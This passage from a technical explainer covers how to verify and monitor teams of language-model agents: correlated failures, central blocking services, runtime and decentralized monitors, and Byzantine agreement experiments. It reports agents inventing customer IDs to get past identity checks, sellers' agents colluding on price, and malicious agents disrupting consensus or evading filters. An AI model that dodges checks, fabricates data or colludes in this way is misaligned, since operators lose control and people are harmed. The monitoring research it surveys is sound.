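If the second agent is a backup, so that the system fails only when both agents fail, adding it lowers the failure rate from 10% to about 9.5%. A developer who multiplied the two agents' failure rates would expect 1%.

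In a chain, where both agents must succeed, the same overlap helps. At least one agent fails on 0.2 − 0.095 = 10.5% of missions, so the chain succeeds on 89.5%, while multiplication predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In general, if the agents' failure rates are *f*₁ and *f*₂,

P(both fail) = *f*₁*f*₂ + *c*
P(both succeed) = (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) + *c*,

where *c* is the covariance of the two failures. It is positive when the agents tend to fail together, and here it is about 0.085. Multiplying reliabilities is then too optimistic for a backup and too cautious for a chain, by the same amount.

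The 6,000 missions with two copies of Mistral Small show both effects. Both copies succeeded on 59.7% of missions, against a predicted 38.1%, and both failed on 36.3%, against a predicted 14.6%. Bhardwaj warned in February that the product would be "optimistic" for a chain whose agents share a model. The August paper proves that the product is pessimistic for a chain of two agents when the dependence is positive.

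Dependence can also be negative, for example when agents compete. Suppose two purchasing agents each need 60 from a budget of 100, and each gets it half the time. Multiplying their success rates gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the actual chance is zero because the budget can't cover both. So even for a chain, multiplying isn't safe unless the developer knows that one agent's success doesn't make another's less likely.

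A reviewing agent is a kind of backup, because an error gets through only if one agent makes it and the reviewer misses it. A reviewer that shares the other agent's blind spots gives less protection than their separate error rates suggest. The experiment did not measure this directly, since both agents did tasks rather than review each other's work, and finding an error may be easier or harder than avoiding one.

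### A lower bound without independence

A developer who knows only the separate success rates can still calculate a lower bound for a chain. The chance that at least one agent fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, which it reaches if no two failures ever coincide. For *m* agents with success rates *p*₁ to *pₘ*, this gives

P(all succeed) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *pₘ*)] = *p*₁ + … + *pₘ* − (*m* − 1),

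or 0 if the result is negative. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the four failure rates add up to 1, so the bound is 0. The worst case is possible: if exactly one agent fails on every mission and they take turns, each succeeds on 75% of missions but the chain never does. If all four always fail on the same missions, the chain succeeds 75% of the time. Independence would give 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

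The bound works much better when failures are rare. For the earlier chain of five agents and four handoffs, it is 1 − (5 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.02) = 0.67, only slightly below the 0.714 calculated by assuming independence. But larger teams need more reliable agents for the bound to be useful. If all *m* agents have the same success rate, the bound is zero unless that rate exceeds 1 − 1/*m*, which is 90% for ten agents and 99% for a hundred.

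Measuring how often pairs of agents succeed together can raise the bound. Suppose agents A, B and C each succeed on 60% of missions, so the bound is zero. Tests then show that each pair succeeds together on 46.5% of missions. A succeeds on every mission where A and B both succeed, and on every mission where A and C both succeed, so both groups fall within A's 60%. They must therefore overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all missions, where all three agents succeed.

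Bhardwaj and colleagues automated this reasoning with linear programming, which finds the lowest or highest value that a set of constraints allows. Their program calculates the lowest chance that all agents succeed, across every joint distribution of successes and failures that fits the measurements, with a margin for sampling error. They applied it to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions. From the success rates of single agents and pairs, the program certified a lower bound of 0.2455 at 95% confidence. Adding the rates at which each group of three succeeded together raised the bound to 0.4116.

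All four copies actually succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. Sampling error explains most of the remaining gap. If the measured rates were exact, the data on groups of three would put the true rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

Fitting a standard statistical model of how the failures depend on one another, instead of using the linear program, can give a lower bound that is too high. In one simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues chose a true distribution that had the same single and pairwise success rates as the fitted model but a lower chance of all three agents succeeding. The model's lower bound on that chance was supposed to be valid 95% of the time, but it was valid in 36% of trials with 250 missions and only 1% with 2,000. The rate fell because more data gave a more precise estimate of the wrong value. The linear program's bound was valid in every trial.

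The linear program is most useful when developers have tested small groups of agents together but never the whole team. If they can run the whole team on enough missions, they can measure its success rate directly. The 717 missions would then support a floor of about 0.50, higher than the program's 0.41. The program also has to include 2ᵐ combinations of success and failure for *m* agents. That is 16 for four agents but about 10¹⁵ for fifty, so the size of this problem grows exponentially too.

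The 90% overlap is unlikely to apply to agents in general. The models in the main experiment were small and failed on more than a third of missions. Using a different model for the second agent also changed how capable that agent was, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difference from the effect of capability. All the missions came from two fields and ran within about four hours on one day, and the same researchers wrote the contracts and the scoring program. The finding that copies tend to fail together is more likely to generalize than the exact figure.

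A certified floor also applies only to the models, team layout and mix of missions in the test, so updating a model invalidates it. An attacker who can choose the missions can make failures far more common than they were in testing. The floor is a lower bound on the probability that all the agents keep their own contracts. Keeping those contracts guarantees a system-wide property only if the contracts imply it, as the purchasing agents' quotas imply that the team stays within the shared budget. But software that blocks any purchase over an agent's quota can enforce that limit without relying on the agent.

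## What can a central service check?

A central service can check any safety property that depends only on actions passing through it, and it can prevent violations if it can block those actions in time. Because it tracks the whole account, it can let one agent use money that another leaves unspent, which fixed quotas don't allow. Checking is harder if the service receives only logs of past actions, since separate logs may not show which of two events came first.

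### One request at a time

A service that controls the agents' actions repeats these steps:

1. An agent submits an action it wants to take, such as a purchase of up to 40.
2. The service puts the request in a queue, which gives all requests a single order.
3. It calculates the joint state that the action would lead to.
4. It evaluates the property in that state.
5. It allows the action and updates its record, or blocks the action and tells the agent why.

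A service that receives reports of completed actions can follow the same steps, but at the end it can only raise an alarm.

To protect the shared budget of 100, the service records how much the agents have spent and how much it has reserved for purchases in progress. It allows a request only if spending, existing reservations and the maximum cost of the new purchase total no more than 100. When an agent pays, the service replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

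| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A requests up to 40: allowed | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| B requests up to 40: allowed | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| C requests up to 40: blocked | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| A pays 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| D requests up to 30: allowed | 30 | 70 | 0 |

The sum of spending and reservations starts at 0. A new reservation can't raise it above 100, and a payment can't raise it, so the sum never exceeds 100. This argument covers any number of agents and any order of requests. The service stores only two totals and the open reservations, so it avoids state explosion. But the argument holds only if the service itself works, no purchase costs more than its reservation, and no agent can pay without going through the service.

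The service must also check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if A and B each ask for 60 at the same time, it may see the same 100 available for both requests before it reserves anything, which is the same race condition the agents originally had.

A lock prevents this by making B's request wait until the service has reserved the money for A. Another solution is a conditional update, such as "change the reserved amount from 0 to 60, but only if it is still 0". B's update then fails, and the service repeats the check with 40 free and blocks the request.

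Reservations can also get stuck. If an agent crashes while paying, the service may have no record of whether the money has left the account. If the service releases the reservation after a time limit and the payment did go through, the agents could exceed the budget. Keeping the reservation protects the budget but may block other purchases until the bank confirms what happened.

### What a runtime monitor can decide

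A runtime monitor can give one of three verdicts on the trace so far. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise. Some properties never allow a final verdict:

| Property | Verdicts a monitor can reach |
|---|---|
| Spending never exceeds 100, and agents may keep buying forever | False, not yet known |
| Spending never exceeds 100, and each of four agents buys at most once | True, false, not yet known |
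| The team eventually places an order | True, not yet known |
| Every request eventually gets an answer, and new requests may always arrive | Not yet known |

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must decide from the steps taken so far, so if it stops one run after ten steps, it must also stop every other run that begins with the same ten steps. Every run it rejects therefore has a finite beginning that no acceptable run shares, which is the defining feature of a safety property.

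A monitor can't enforce every safety property by stopping a run. For example, if every request must get an answer within ten minutes, stopping the team when time runs out doesn't produce an answer. The monitor also can't enforce a rule about actions it doesn't see or can't block.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors that can hold back or insert actions can also enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. For example, "every order that goes out is eventually paid for" is a liveness property. A service can enforce it by holding each order until the agent submits the payment, then releasing both, so an unpaid order never goes out.

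### Separate logs without a common clock

Sometimes agents act on different machines and the service gets only their logs. The machines' clocks may disagree, so timestamps show the order of two events only if they differ by more than the possible clock error. Language-model agents often take seconds to complete an action, so ordinary clock synchronization may be good enough, provided the service can trust the timestamps.

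Without reliable timestamps, the service has to work out the order of events from the logs. As Leslie Lamport explained in 1978, the events within one log are in order, and an agent must send a message before another can receive it. Combining these facts puts some events from different logs in order. Any two events that remain unordered could have happened in either order.

A joint state corresponds to one point in each agent's log. It is consistent if, whenever it includes the receipt of a message, it also includes the sending of that message. Suppose four agents each log nine events and exchange no messages. Each log has ten possible points, one before the first event and one after each event, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 consistent joint states. A common clock that put all 36 events in order would leave only 37 of these states.

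Messages reduce the number of consistent combinations. If A sends a message in its ninth event and B receives it in its first event, B can't have started before A finished. A and B then have 19 combinations instead of 100, and the whole team has 1,900.

The service may therefore be unable to determine whether the agents broke a rule. If A and B are both editing the same file in some consistent joint states, they may have edited it at the same time, but the logs don't prove it. A violation is certain only if every possible order of events passes through such a state.

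K. Mani Chandy and Lamport showed in 1985 how to record a consistent joint state, called a snapshot, while the agents keep working. Their method assumes that every channel delivers all messages in the order sent:

1. One agent records its own state and sends a marker on each outgoing channel before any further messages.
2. When another agent receives its first marker, it records its state and sends markers in the same way.
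3. After recording its state, each agent also records the messages that arrive on each incoming channel before that channel's marker. These messages were in transit.

Suppose A and B each have a quota of 50, and A transfers 20 of its quota to B. If the service reads A's quota after the transfer leaves and B's before it arrives, it finds 30 + 50 = 80. If it reads A's quota before the transfer leaves and B's after it arrives, it finds 50 + 70 = 120 and raises a false alarm. A snapshot counts the 20 exactly once, whether it is with A, with B or in transit, so the total is always 100.

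The recorded joint state may never have occurred, but it is consistent with the order of events that the messages establish. This is enough to check stable properties, which stay true once they become true. If a snapshot shows agents in a deadlock, they are still in it. But two agents might edit the same file and finish between snapshots, so the service has to search the logs to find this.

That search can be hard even for a single finished run. In 1995, Craig Chase and Vijay Garg proved that deciding whether any consistent joint state satisfies a given property is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. If *n* agents exchange no messages, and each has a variable that starts as false and a single event that makes it true, the run has 2ⁿ consistent joint states, one for each way of assigning true or false to the variables. Finding one that satisfies a logical formula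 is therefore the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

Many useful properties are easier to check. To find out whether A and B could have edited a file at the same time, the service starts with the first edit in each log. If the logs show that A's edit ended before B's began, the service moves on to A's next edit, because the finished one can't overlap with any later edit by B. If they show that B's edit ended before A's began, it moves on to B's next edit. If they show neither, the two edits could have overlapped. The service never has to go back to an earlier edit, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of edits.

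Chase and Garg also found an efficient method for sums, which solves a network-flow problem. It can determine, for example, whether the total storage that several agents were using could ever have exceeded a limit. Total spending is even easier to check if there are no refunds, because it never falls and the service can add up the final amounts.

### Conflicts over shared data

Language-model agents leave a lot of time for conflicts, because a model may spend seconds or minutes generating text between reading shared data and writing its result. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, gives formal definitions of four faults:

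- **Stale generation:** an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then writes a result based on the old value.
- **Phantom tool:** an agent plans to use a tool that is no longer available when it makes the call.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent's result remains in use after the system has withdrawn the work it was based on.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one in which it issued them.

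The purchasing agents' overspending involved stale generation. B read a balance of 100 at step 2, A changed it to 60 at step 5, and B paid at step 6 using the old balance. Khan wrote a detector for this fault and used computer-checked proofs to show that it flags exactly the traces that fit the definition of stale generation. The detector finds the stale read, not the overspending, so it would flag the same trace even if the budget were 200.

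A service can prevent stale generation by locking other agents out of the data until the first agent has finished. It can also let agents work in parallel and validate each result before writing it. If the data an agent read has since changed, the service discards the result and the agent may try again. Validating and writing must be one indivisible step, like checking and reserving. With validation, B would have to read the new balance of 60 before buying, and C and D would find only 20 left.

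Khan tested both methods in 900 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of task and method. The table shows the share of sessions with stale generation.

| Task | No protection | Locks | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and review a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan and carry out a task | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prioritize and resolve a ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The remaining 3% occurred because this version of validation didn't check agents that only read data, even when they passed their conclusions on to others. A stricter version checks them too. The rates are weak evidence of how common the fault is, because the tasks were designed to produce or avoid it. In the document task, both methods had rates of zero because they discarded the reviewer's result in every session, which prevented a stale review but left the document without any review.

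Validation didn't noticeably raise the average cost of a session, although a more sensitive paired comparison showed agents using about 8% more tokens on the planning task. Locks raised the cost of the ticket task by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made little difference on the other two tasks. In a separate stress test of validation, the percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the percentage of attempts that failed and had to restart. If half of the attempts fail, agents use roughly 54% more tokens.

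Stale data doesn't always affect the result. Khan repeated some of the agents' decisions with up-to-date values. This changed the reviewer's verdict in all 43 cases and the engineer's solution in 18 of 33, but it changed none of the editor's 100 texts. A service that discards every result based on stale data will therefore discard some good work.

Conflicts over shared data also occur in software that developers already use. Letta, a system for agents with long-term memory, lets several agents edit the same block of text. When four agents each added one step to a shared plan in each of six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error message. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, has a component that runs tool calls at the same time. In a test with simulated tools, GPT-4o-mini's actions took effect in the wrong order in 22 of 30 runs. In some runs, the program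 sent live traffic to a database before creating it. The conversation log always showed the correct order, so a service that read only that log would have missed the fault.

However, Khan found no stale generation in 600 traces from a public collection of runs by multi-agent systems. Agents read and wrote shared data in a way that would allow it in only a few of those traces. Whether a team needs this kind of service therefore depends on how it shares its data.

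### What blocking costs

Blocking a bad action doesn't complete the task. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study highlighted in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The study covers 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

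In the strictest setup, the same model planned each action, proposed it, and checked it against the company's policy. When the check blocked an action, the agent could revise its proposal, but it rarely went on to complete the task. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 21% of the simpler cases and close to 0% of the complex retail tasks. In many of the tasks that were completed, the agent broke the rules, often by inventing a customer ID to get past the identity check. Agents with extra checks used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

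These figures are weak evidence about central services in general. The verifier was a language model, and after three failed attempts the system let the last proposal through. The 94% is the highest rate observed, and Sah and colleagues describe it once as a share of actions and once as a share of conversations. Such small models may rarely complete these tasks safely even without blocking, so a safe completion rate below 5% doesn't show how much blocking hinders them.

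Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating. They looked for newer studies until August 30, 2026, and found no independent replication. They mention a related benchmark in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks without breaking a safety rule, but the benchmark didn't test blocking.

Other experiments found that checks can help agents finish their tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used ordinary programs to check an airline agent's actions against the company's rules and the booking database. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment gave almost the same gain. Before the checks were added, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state with no error message. The checks blocked some of these wrong changes and returned the reason to the agent,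 so it could try something else.

Nearly all the gain came from a single check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another check was right only 5% of the time. The checks added little in a retail setting where the tools already enforced the rules. GPT-5.2 improved too, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once.

A service can also guide the agent to a permitted action instead of only refusing a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues describe a system, Agent-C, that does this while the model generates a tool call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and the task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

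The harm from blocking therefore seems to depend on how accurate the checks are and whether the agent has a permitted alternative. But the customer-service experiments tested only one agent at a time. In a team, a refusal can also affect agents that did nothing wrong, for example if D is waiting for parts that C was not allowed to buy. None of these studies measured that effect.

### Who can install the service?

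A central service can guarantee a system-wide property only if someone can make every relevant agent use it. Reid and colleagues warn that even an organization that runs all the agents may lose this control without noticing. If a customer or supplier starts using an agent to deal with the organization's agents, the group now includes an agent that the organization doesn't govern.

When several organizations share a system, they can negotiate the rules themselves or join a platform that sets them. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint doesn't protect a shared resource, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. They suggest the shared infrastructure enforce quotas or charge for use, and slow or pause the agents when total use passes a threshold. They would keep the threshold secret so that agents can't exploit it, though secrecy makes it harder for well-behaved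 agents to plan.

Someone other than the sellers has to check for price-fixing, because the sellers profit from it. A marketplace can require access to the agents' reasoning logs, compare prices across sellers, and suspend any it suspects of colluding. But a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may also gain from higher prices, so it isn't necessarily neutral.

Even with authority over every agent, the service needs records it can combine. Reid and colleagues propose that each organization cryptographically sign its own part of a shared log. The signature shows who vouched for a record and reveals later changes, but it doesn't prove the recorded action happened. Organizations may also interpret the same record differently. In one example, a buyer and a supplier both hold an order for 18 units of coffee on 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on March 7, while the supplier plans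 to deliver 18 crates on July 3. A service that only checks whether the two records match would miss this disagreement.

Permissions can also go out of date. Suppose a company reduces its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a days-long negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. This is much like stale generation, but here the company can't simply undo the result, because the seller may already have acted on the deal. A shared service could check the limit again just before the agent commits, or delay the deal long enough for a person to cancel it.

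These proposals are largely untested. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents, even internally.

On the open internet, where nobody can require all agents to use a service, Reid and colleagues suggest that an organization cap its own agents' spending and refuse to deal with agents outside infrastructure it trusts. The agents could also check one another without a central service, but nobody could require them to do that either.

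Whoever controls something the agents need, such as access to money, still has some authority over them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognize that an agent made a purchase. A bank can refuse a payment no matter who runs the agent. But it can enforce a limit only on accounts it manages, so if the four purchasing agents paid from accounts at four different banks, no single bank could keep their total within 100.

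## Can every agent take part in checking the whole?

Every agent can take part in checking the whole group, and for many properties this takes few messages and little memory. But the methods that use the least of both work only if every agent does its part of the check correctly. Methods that tolerate faulty agents need more than two thirds of the group to work correctly. A group of copies of one language model may not meet that requirement, because a single flaw can affect all of them at once.

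### Passing on the unfinished part of a check

Suppose agents A and B must never edit the same file at the same time. If each agent's monitor records only that agent's actions, neither monitor can check the rule alone. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) presents a method for such monitors to share the work without reporting every event to a central one. The method accepts rules in linear temporal logic, which describes single runs. At each time step, a monitor can send one message, which arrives at the next step.

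At every step, a monitor rewrites the rule as what still has to be true. "The rule always holds" becomes "the rule holds now, and it always holds from the next step on." The monitor then fills in the facts it can observe. If the part left over depends on a fact the monitor can't observe, the monitor turns that fact into a question about the past and sends the whole leftover part to another monitor that can answer the question. In this example, A edits at step 0 and both agents edit at step 1.

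| Step | A's monitor | B's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A is editing. Sends B: "B was not editing at step 0, and the rule holds from step 1 on" | B is not editing, so there is no conflict. Keeps "the rule holds from step 1 on" |
| 1 | Has nothing left to check | B was not editing at step 0 but is editing now. Sends A: "A was not editing at step 1, and the rule holds from step 2 on" |
| 2 | A was editing at step 1. Reports a violation | Has nothing left to check |

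The two monitors find the violation one step late, using two messages. A central monitor that received a report from each agent at every step would have found it at step 1, but would have needed four messages.

Bauer and Falcone proved that local monitors never report a verdict that a central monitor would not. If a central monitor can reach a verdict, one of *n* local monitors reaches the same verdict at most *n* steps later. Each monitor has to remember only the last *n* steps.

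In simulations with three components, the local monitors sent 24% to 28% as many messages as central monitoring required for randomly generated rules. For common types of rule, such as "every request gets a response", they sent 4% to 22% as many. The average delay was less than one step in every test. Part of the saving arises because the central monitoring used for comparison had every component report at every step, even if nothing had changed.

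Counting messages also ignores their length. Cornebize and Falcone (2014), in *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages*, point out that the rewritten rules keep growing and cause heavy overhead after about 100 events. In their method, each monitor instead keeps a list of the states a central monitor could currently be in, and crosses states off as messages arrive. The list can't have more entries than the central monitor has states.

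*Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah, 2019) notes that a central monitor is a single point of failure. Local monitors are supposed to avoid this, but in the example, A's monitor has nothing left to check at step 1, so if B's monitor crashed then, nobody would detect the conflict. In *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications*, El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018) explicitly assume that no monitor sends wrong information, that every message eventually arrives, and that all components share a common measure of time. The monitors are ordinary programs, so a company can meet the first assumption even if its language-model agents misbehave, provided the agents can't tamper with the monitors.

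In *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to requirements on sets of traces, where each agent's record can count as one trace. They generated either a central monitor with access to every trace or a group of communicating monitors, one per trace, from a single formula. They proved that the two versions behave alike except for the messages the group's monitors exchange. Both give only correct verdicts and detect every violation.

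The proof excludes formulas with a least fixed point, which is used to say that something must eventually happen. For the decentralized version, it also excludes formulas that require agents to be chosen again during the run. It still covers "No two agents ever edit at the same time", because the monitors can fix each pair of agents at the start and follow it throughout. They can't do this for "Whenever one agent places an order, another places one at the same step", because the other agent may be different each time. The central monitor can check that rule, so the decentralized version covers fewer rules.

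### Checking only the neighbors

Local certification checks an arrangement, such as who reports to whom, instead of following a run. Amos Korman, Shay Kutten and David Peleg introduced it under the name of proof-labeling schemes. Each agent receives a certificate, compares it with those of its neighbors (the agents it has a direct link to), and accepts or rejects. Feuilloley (2019), in *Introduction to local certification*, gives two conditions that such a scheme must meet:

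- If the property holds, some assignment of certificates makes every agent accept.
- If the property does not hold, at least one agent rejects, whatever the certificates contain.

The certificates can therefore come from someone the agents don't trust.

Without certificates, agents can't check even some very simple properties this way. An agent in the middle of a long chain has two neighbors, just like every agent in a ring, so it can't tell by looking at its neighbors whether it is in a chain or a ring.

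Now suppose that each agent in a team names one neighbor as its supervisor, except for an orchestrator at the top. The property to check is that these reporting links form a spanning tree, meaning that they connect all the agents without any loops. Each certificate contains the orchestrator's identity and the agent's distance from the orchestrator along the reporting links. Every agent then checks three things:

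1. All its neighbors' certificates name the same orchestrator as its own.
2. If it has no supervisor, its distance is 0 and the certificate names it as the orchestrator.
3. If it has a supervisor, the supervisor's distance is one less than its own.

In a real tree, correct certificates pass all three checks. Links can fail to form a tree in two ways. The first is a loop, such as B reporting to C, C to D, and D to B. If B's distance is 3, C's must be 2, D's must be 1, and B's must be 0, which contradicts the 3. No other numbers work either, so one of the three agents rejects.

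The second possibility is that the links form several separate trees. Each tree has its own top agent, which accepts only if its certificate names it as the orchestrator. The top agents can therefore all accept only if their certificates name different orchestrators. But because the network is connected, two neighbors would then have certificates with different names, and both would reject.

For 1,200 agents, the identity and the distance take 11 bits each, so a certificate has 22 bits. Certificate size grows in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the number of agents. Göös and Suomela (2016), in *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing*, showed that no scheme for spanning trees can have certificates that grow more slowly than this.

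Feuilloley explains the reason with the simpler task of certifying that a network is a chain. If the certificates are too short, they have to repeat, so in a long enough chain two links carry the same pair of certificates. Someone could cut the chain at both links and join the ends of the middle piece to make a ring. Every agent in the ring would see the same certificates as before and wrongly accept the ring as a chain. *Proving there is a leader without naming it* (2025) notes that Göös and Suomela's proof of the log *n* bound works only with rings, so shorter certificates might be enough for some properties in networks that can't contain rings.

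A certified tree can also carry a sum, which makes it useful for the purchasing agents and their budget of 100. Let A be at the top, with B and C reporting to A and D reporting to C, and suppose each agent has spent 40. Each certificate now also contains the total spending of the agent and everyone below it:

| Agent | Own spending | Totals of those reporting to it | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
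| D | 40 | none | 40 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 40 | none | 40 |
| A | 40 | 40 + 80 | 160 |

A rejects because 160 is over the budget. If someone forged C's total as 20, A's total would come to exactly 100 and A would accept. But C would reject, because its own 40 and D's 40 make 80, not 20.

This protects the team against false certificates, but not against dishonest agents. C could ignore the mismatch or understate its own spending. A faulty agent could also block the team by rejecting a correct total, since one rejection is enough. The certificates describe a single moment, so someone has to update them after each purchase.

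### When every agent needs the whole picture

One scheme works for any property of a connected network, but each agent has to hold and process a lot of data. Every agent gets a map of the whole network, checks that its neighbors have the same map and that its own links are correct on it, and then decides alone whether the property holds, as a central service would. The map is a table with a row and a column for each agent, so it takes about *n*² bits for *n* agents. For 1,200 agents, that is 1.44 million bits each, compared with 22 for the tree.

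Some properties can't be checked with much smaller certificates. One is symmetry, which means that the agents can trade places without changing the pattern of links. Imagine two groups with identical internal links, joined by a long chain of agents. The agents in the chain have to confirm that the groups match, but only their certificates can carry information from one end to the other. If two different pairs of groups had the same certificates in the chain, someone could connect a group from one pair to a group from the other, and every agent would accept the mismatch. Each possible group therefore needs different certificates in the chain, and there are so many possible groups that the certificates need on the order of *n*² bits.

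The sizes below come from Feuilloley and from Göös and Suomela.

| Property of a network of *n* agents | Bits per agent |
|---|---|
| No two neighbors have the same assigned role | 0 |
| The agents can form two groups with links only between the groups | 1 |
| The reporting links form a spanning tree | order log *n* |
| Every agent can reach every other in at most *k* links | between order *n*/*k* and order *n* log *n* |
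| The network is symmetric | order *n*² |
| Any other property | at most order *n*² |

Real networks may be easier to check. *Reductions in local certification* (2025) notes that certificates of order *n* log *n* are enough for any property if each agent has a fixed limit on its links, since a list of links is then much shorter than a full table. It also helps if the agents can send random challenges to whoever supplies the certificates. According to *Compact Distributed Interactive Proofs for the Recognition of Cographs and Distance-Hereditary Graphs* (2020), this shrinks certificates for symmetry to order log *n*, but the agents have to accept a small chance of error.

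### Agreement when some members lie

A faulty agent might tell different neighbors different things. Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty agent may do anything, including contradicting itself in this way. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in the early 1980s that, without signed messages, a group can reach agreement despite *f* Byzantine members only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members in total.

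In their version of the problem, one member announces a value to the others. All sound members must settle on the same value, and if the announcer is sound, it must be the value announced. To see why three members can't cope with even one fault, suppose A makes the announcement and compare two cases:

- A is sound and tells both B and C to buy. C is faulty and tells B that A said "wait".
- A is faulty and tells B to buy but C to wait. C is sound and truthfully tells B that A said "wait".

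B receives the same messages in both cases. It has to buy in the first case, because A is sound, so it also buys in the second. By the same reasoning, C has to do what A told it in the second case, and waits. B and C then disagree, although both are sound. More messages don't help, because the faulty member can keep its story consistent. Signatures would help, because C could not forge a signed "wait" from A.

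In a group of four with at most one faulty member, A tells B, C and D a value, and they tell one another what A said. Each then follows the majority of the three reports, or a fixed default if there is no majority. If A is sound, at most one report is false, so the majority matches what A said. If A is faulty, B, C and D are sound and all have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

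Larger groups often use voting. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a proposal for networks of language models, requires 2*f* + 1 votes out of 3*f* + 1 when all votes count equally, where *f* is the number of faulty members the group can tolerate. With ten members, three of them faulty, a decision needs seven votes. Two conflicting decisions cannot both pass, because any two sets of seven share at least four members, and at least one of those four is sound and would not vote for both. The seven sound members can also reach a decision without the faulty ones.

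Tolerating more faults takes more time. To tolerate *f* faults, exact agreement needs at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case, a classical result that Anand and Pappas (2026) restate in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. A group of 1,200 agents could tolerate at most 399 faults, which would take at least 400 rounds. If every agent wrote to every other, each round would involve about 1.44 million messages.

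The four purchasing agents are just enough to tolerate one fault, so they can all end up with the same list of planned purchases even if one gives different figures to different colleagues. But the protocol doesn't ensure that the figures are true. A faulty agent can tell everyone it will spend 10 and then spend 40, and only something that controls the payment can stop it.

### Can language-model agents follow the protocol?

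The theorem assumes that sound members follow the protocol exactly, but small language models often fail to agree even when no agent is trying to prevent it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to settle on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent started with a random number, and the agents exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if two thirds voted to stop. A run succeeded if all sound agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

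Only 41.6% of 600 runs without faulty agents succeeded. The rate was 46.6% for groups of 4 agents and 33.3% for groups of 16. Agents based on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Warning the larger model that malicious agents might be present lowered its rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

These are poor results for an easy task. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another, and unlike in the hidden profile task, no private facts affected the right choice. An ordinary program could solve the task in one exchange by having every agent adopt the lowest number.

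Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight sound ones. Success collapsed with just one malicious agent, although under the theorem eight sound members can handle three. The attackers were also weaker than the theorem allows, because they had to send everyone the same message. They rarely made the group stop on a bad result. Usually the agents ran out of time, so the attackers mainly damaged liveness.

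Anand and Pappas tested whether a classical technique helps. Before a sound agent's model read the proposals, a program removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers. The tests used 15 sound agents based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, plus varying numbers of malicious ones. The table covers sets of ten runs under different settings.

| Malicious agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
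|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% to 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% to 50% | 90% to 100% |

Here too, the unaided agents failed when the number of malicious members was well below the theoretical limit, which is seven for a group with 15 sound members. The filter still worked when the program overestimated the number of malicious members. It also helped when there were none, raising agreement from 60% to 100% in one set of runs.

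These measured results are not guaranteed. The classical theorem also requires each member to calculate its next value by a fixed rule, but in this experiment the language model chose that value. The malicious agents pushed towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker proposing values within the normal range could evade it. Both studies also used models far smaller than the best current ones, so more capable agents may well agree more reliably. A developer can also avoid the problem by having ordinary software run the protocol and asking the model only for its initial judgment.

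### A claim to have beaten the limit

Zheng, Chen and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) that groups of seven language-model agents can work well with six Byzantine members, far more than the classical limit of two. The group answered 90% of math questions and 80% of safety questions correctly when every agent could communicate with every other, but 70% and 20% when the agents formed a chain.

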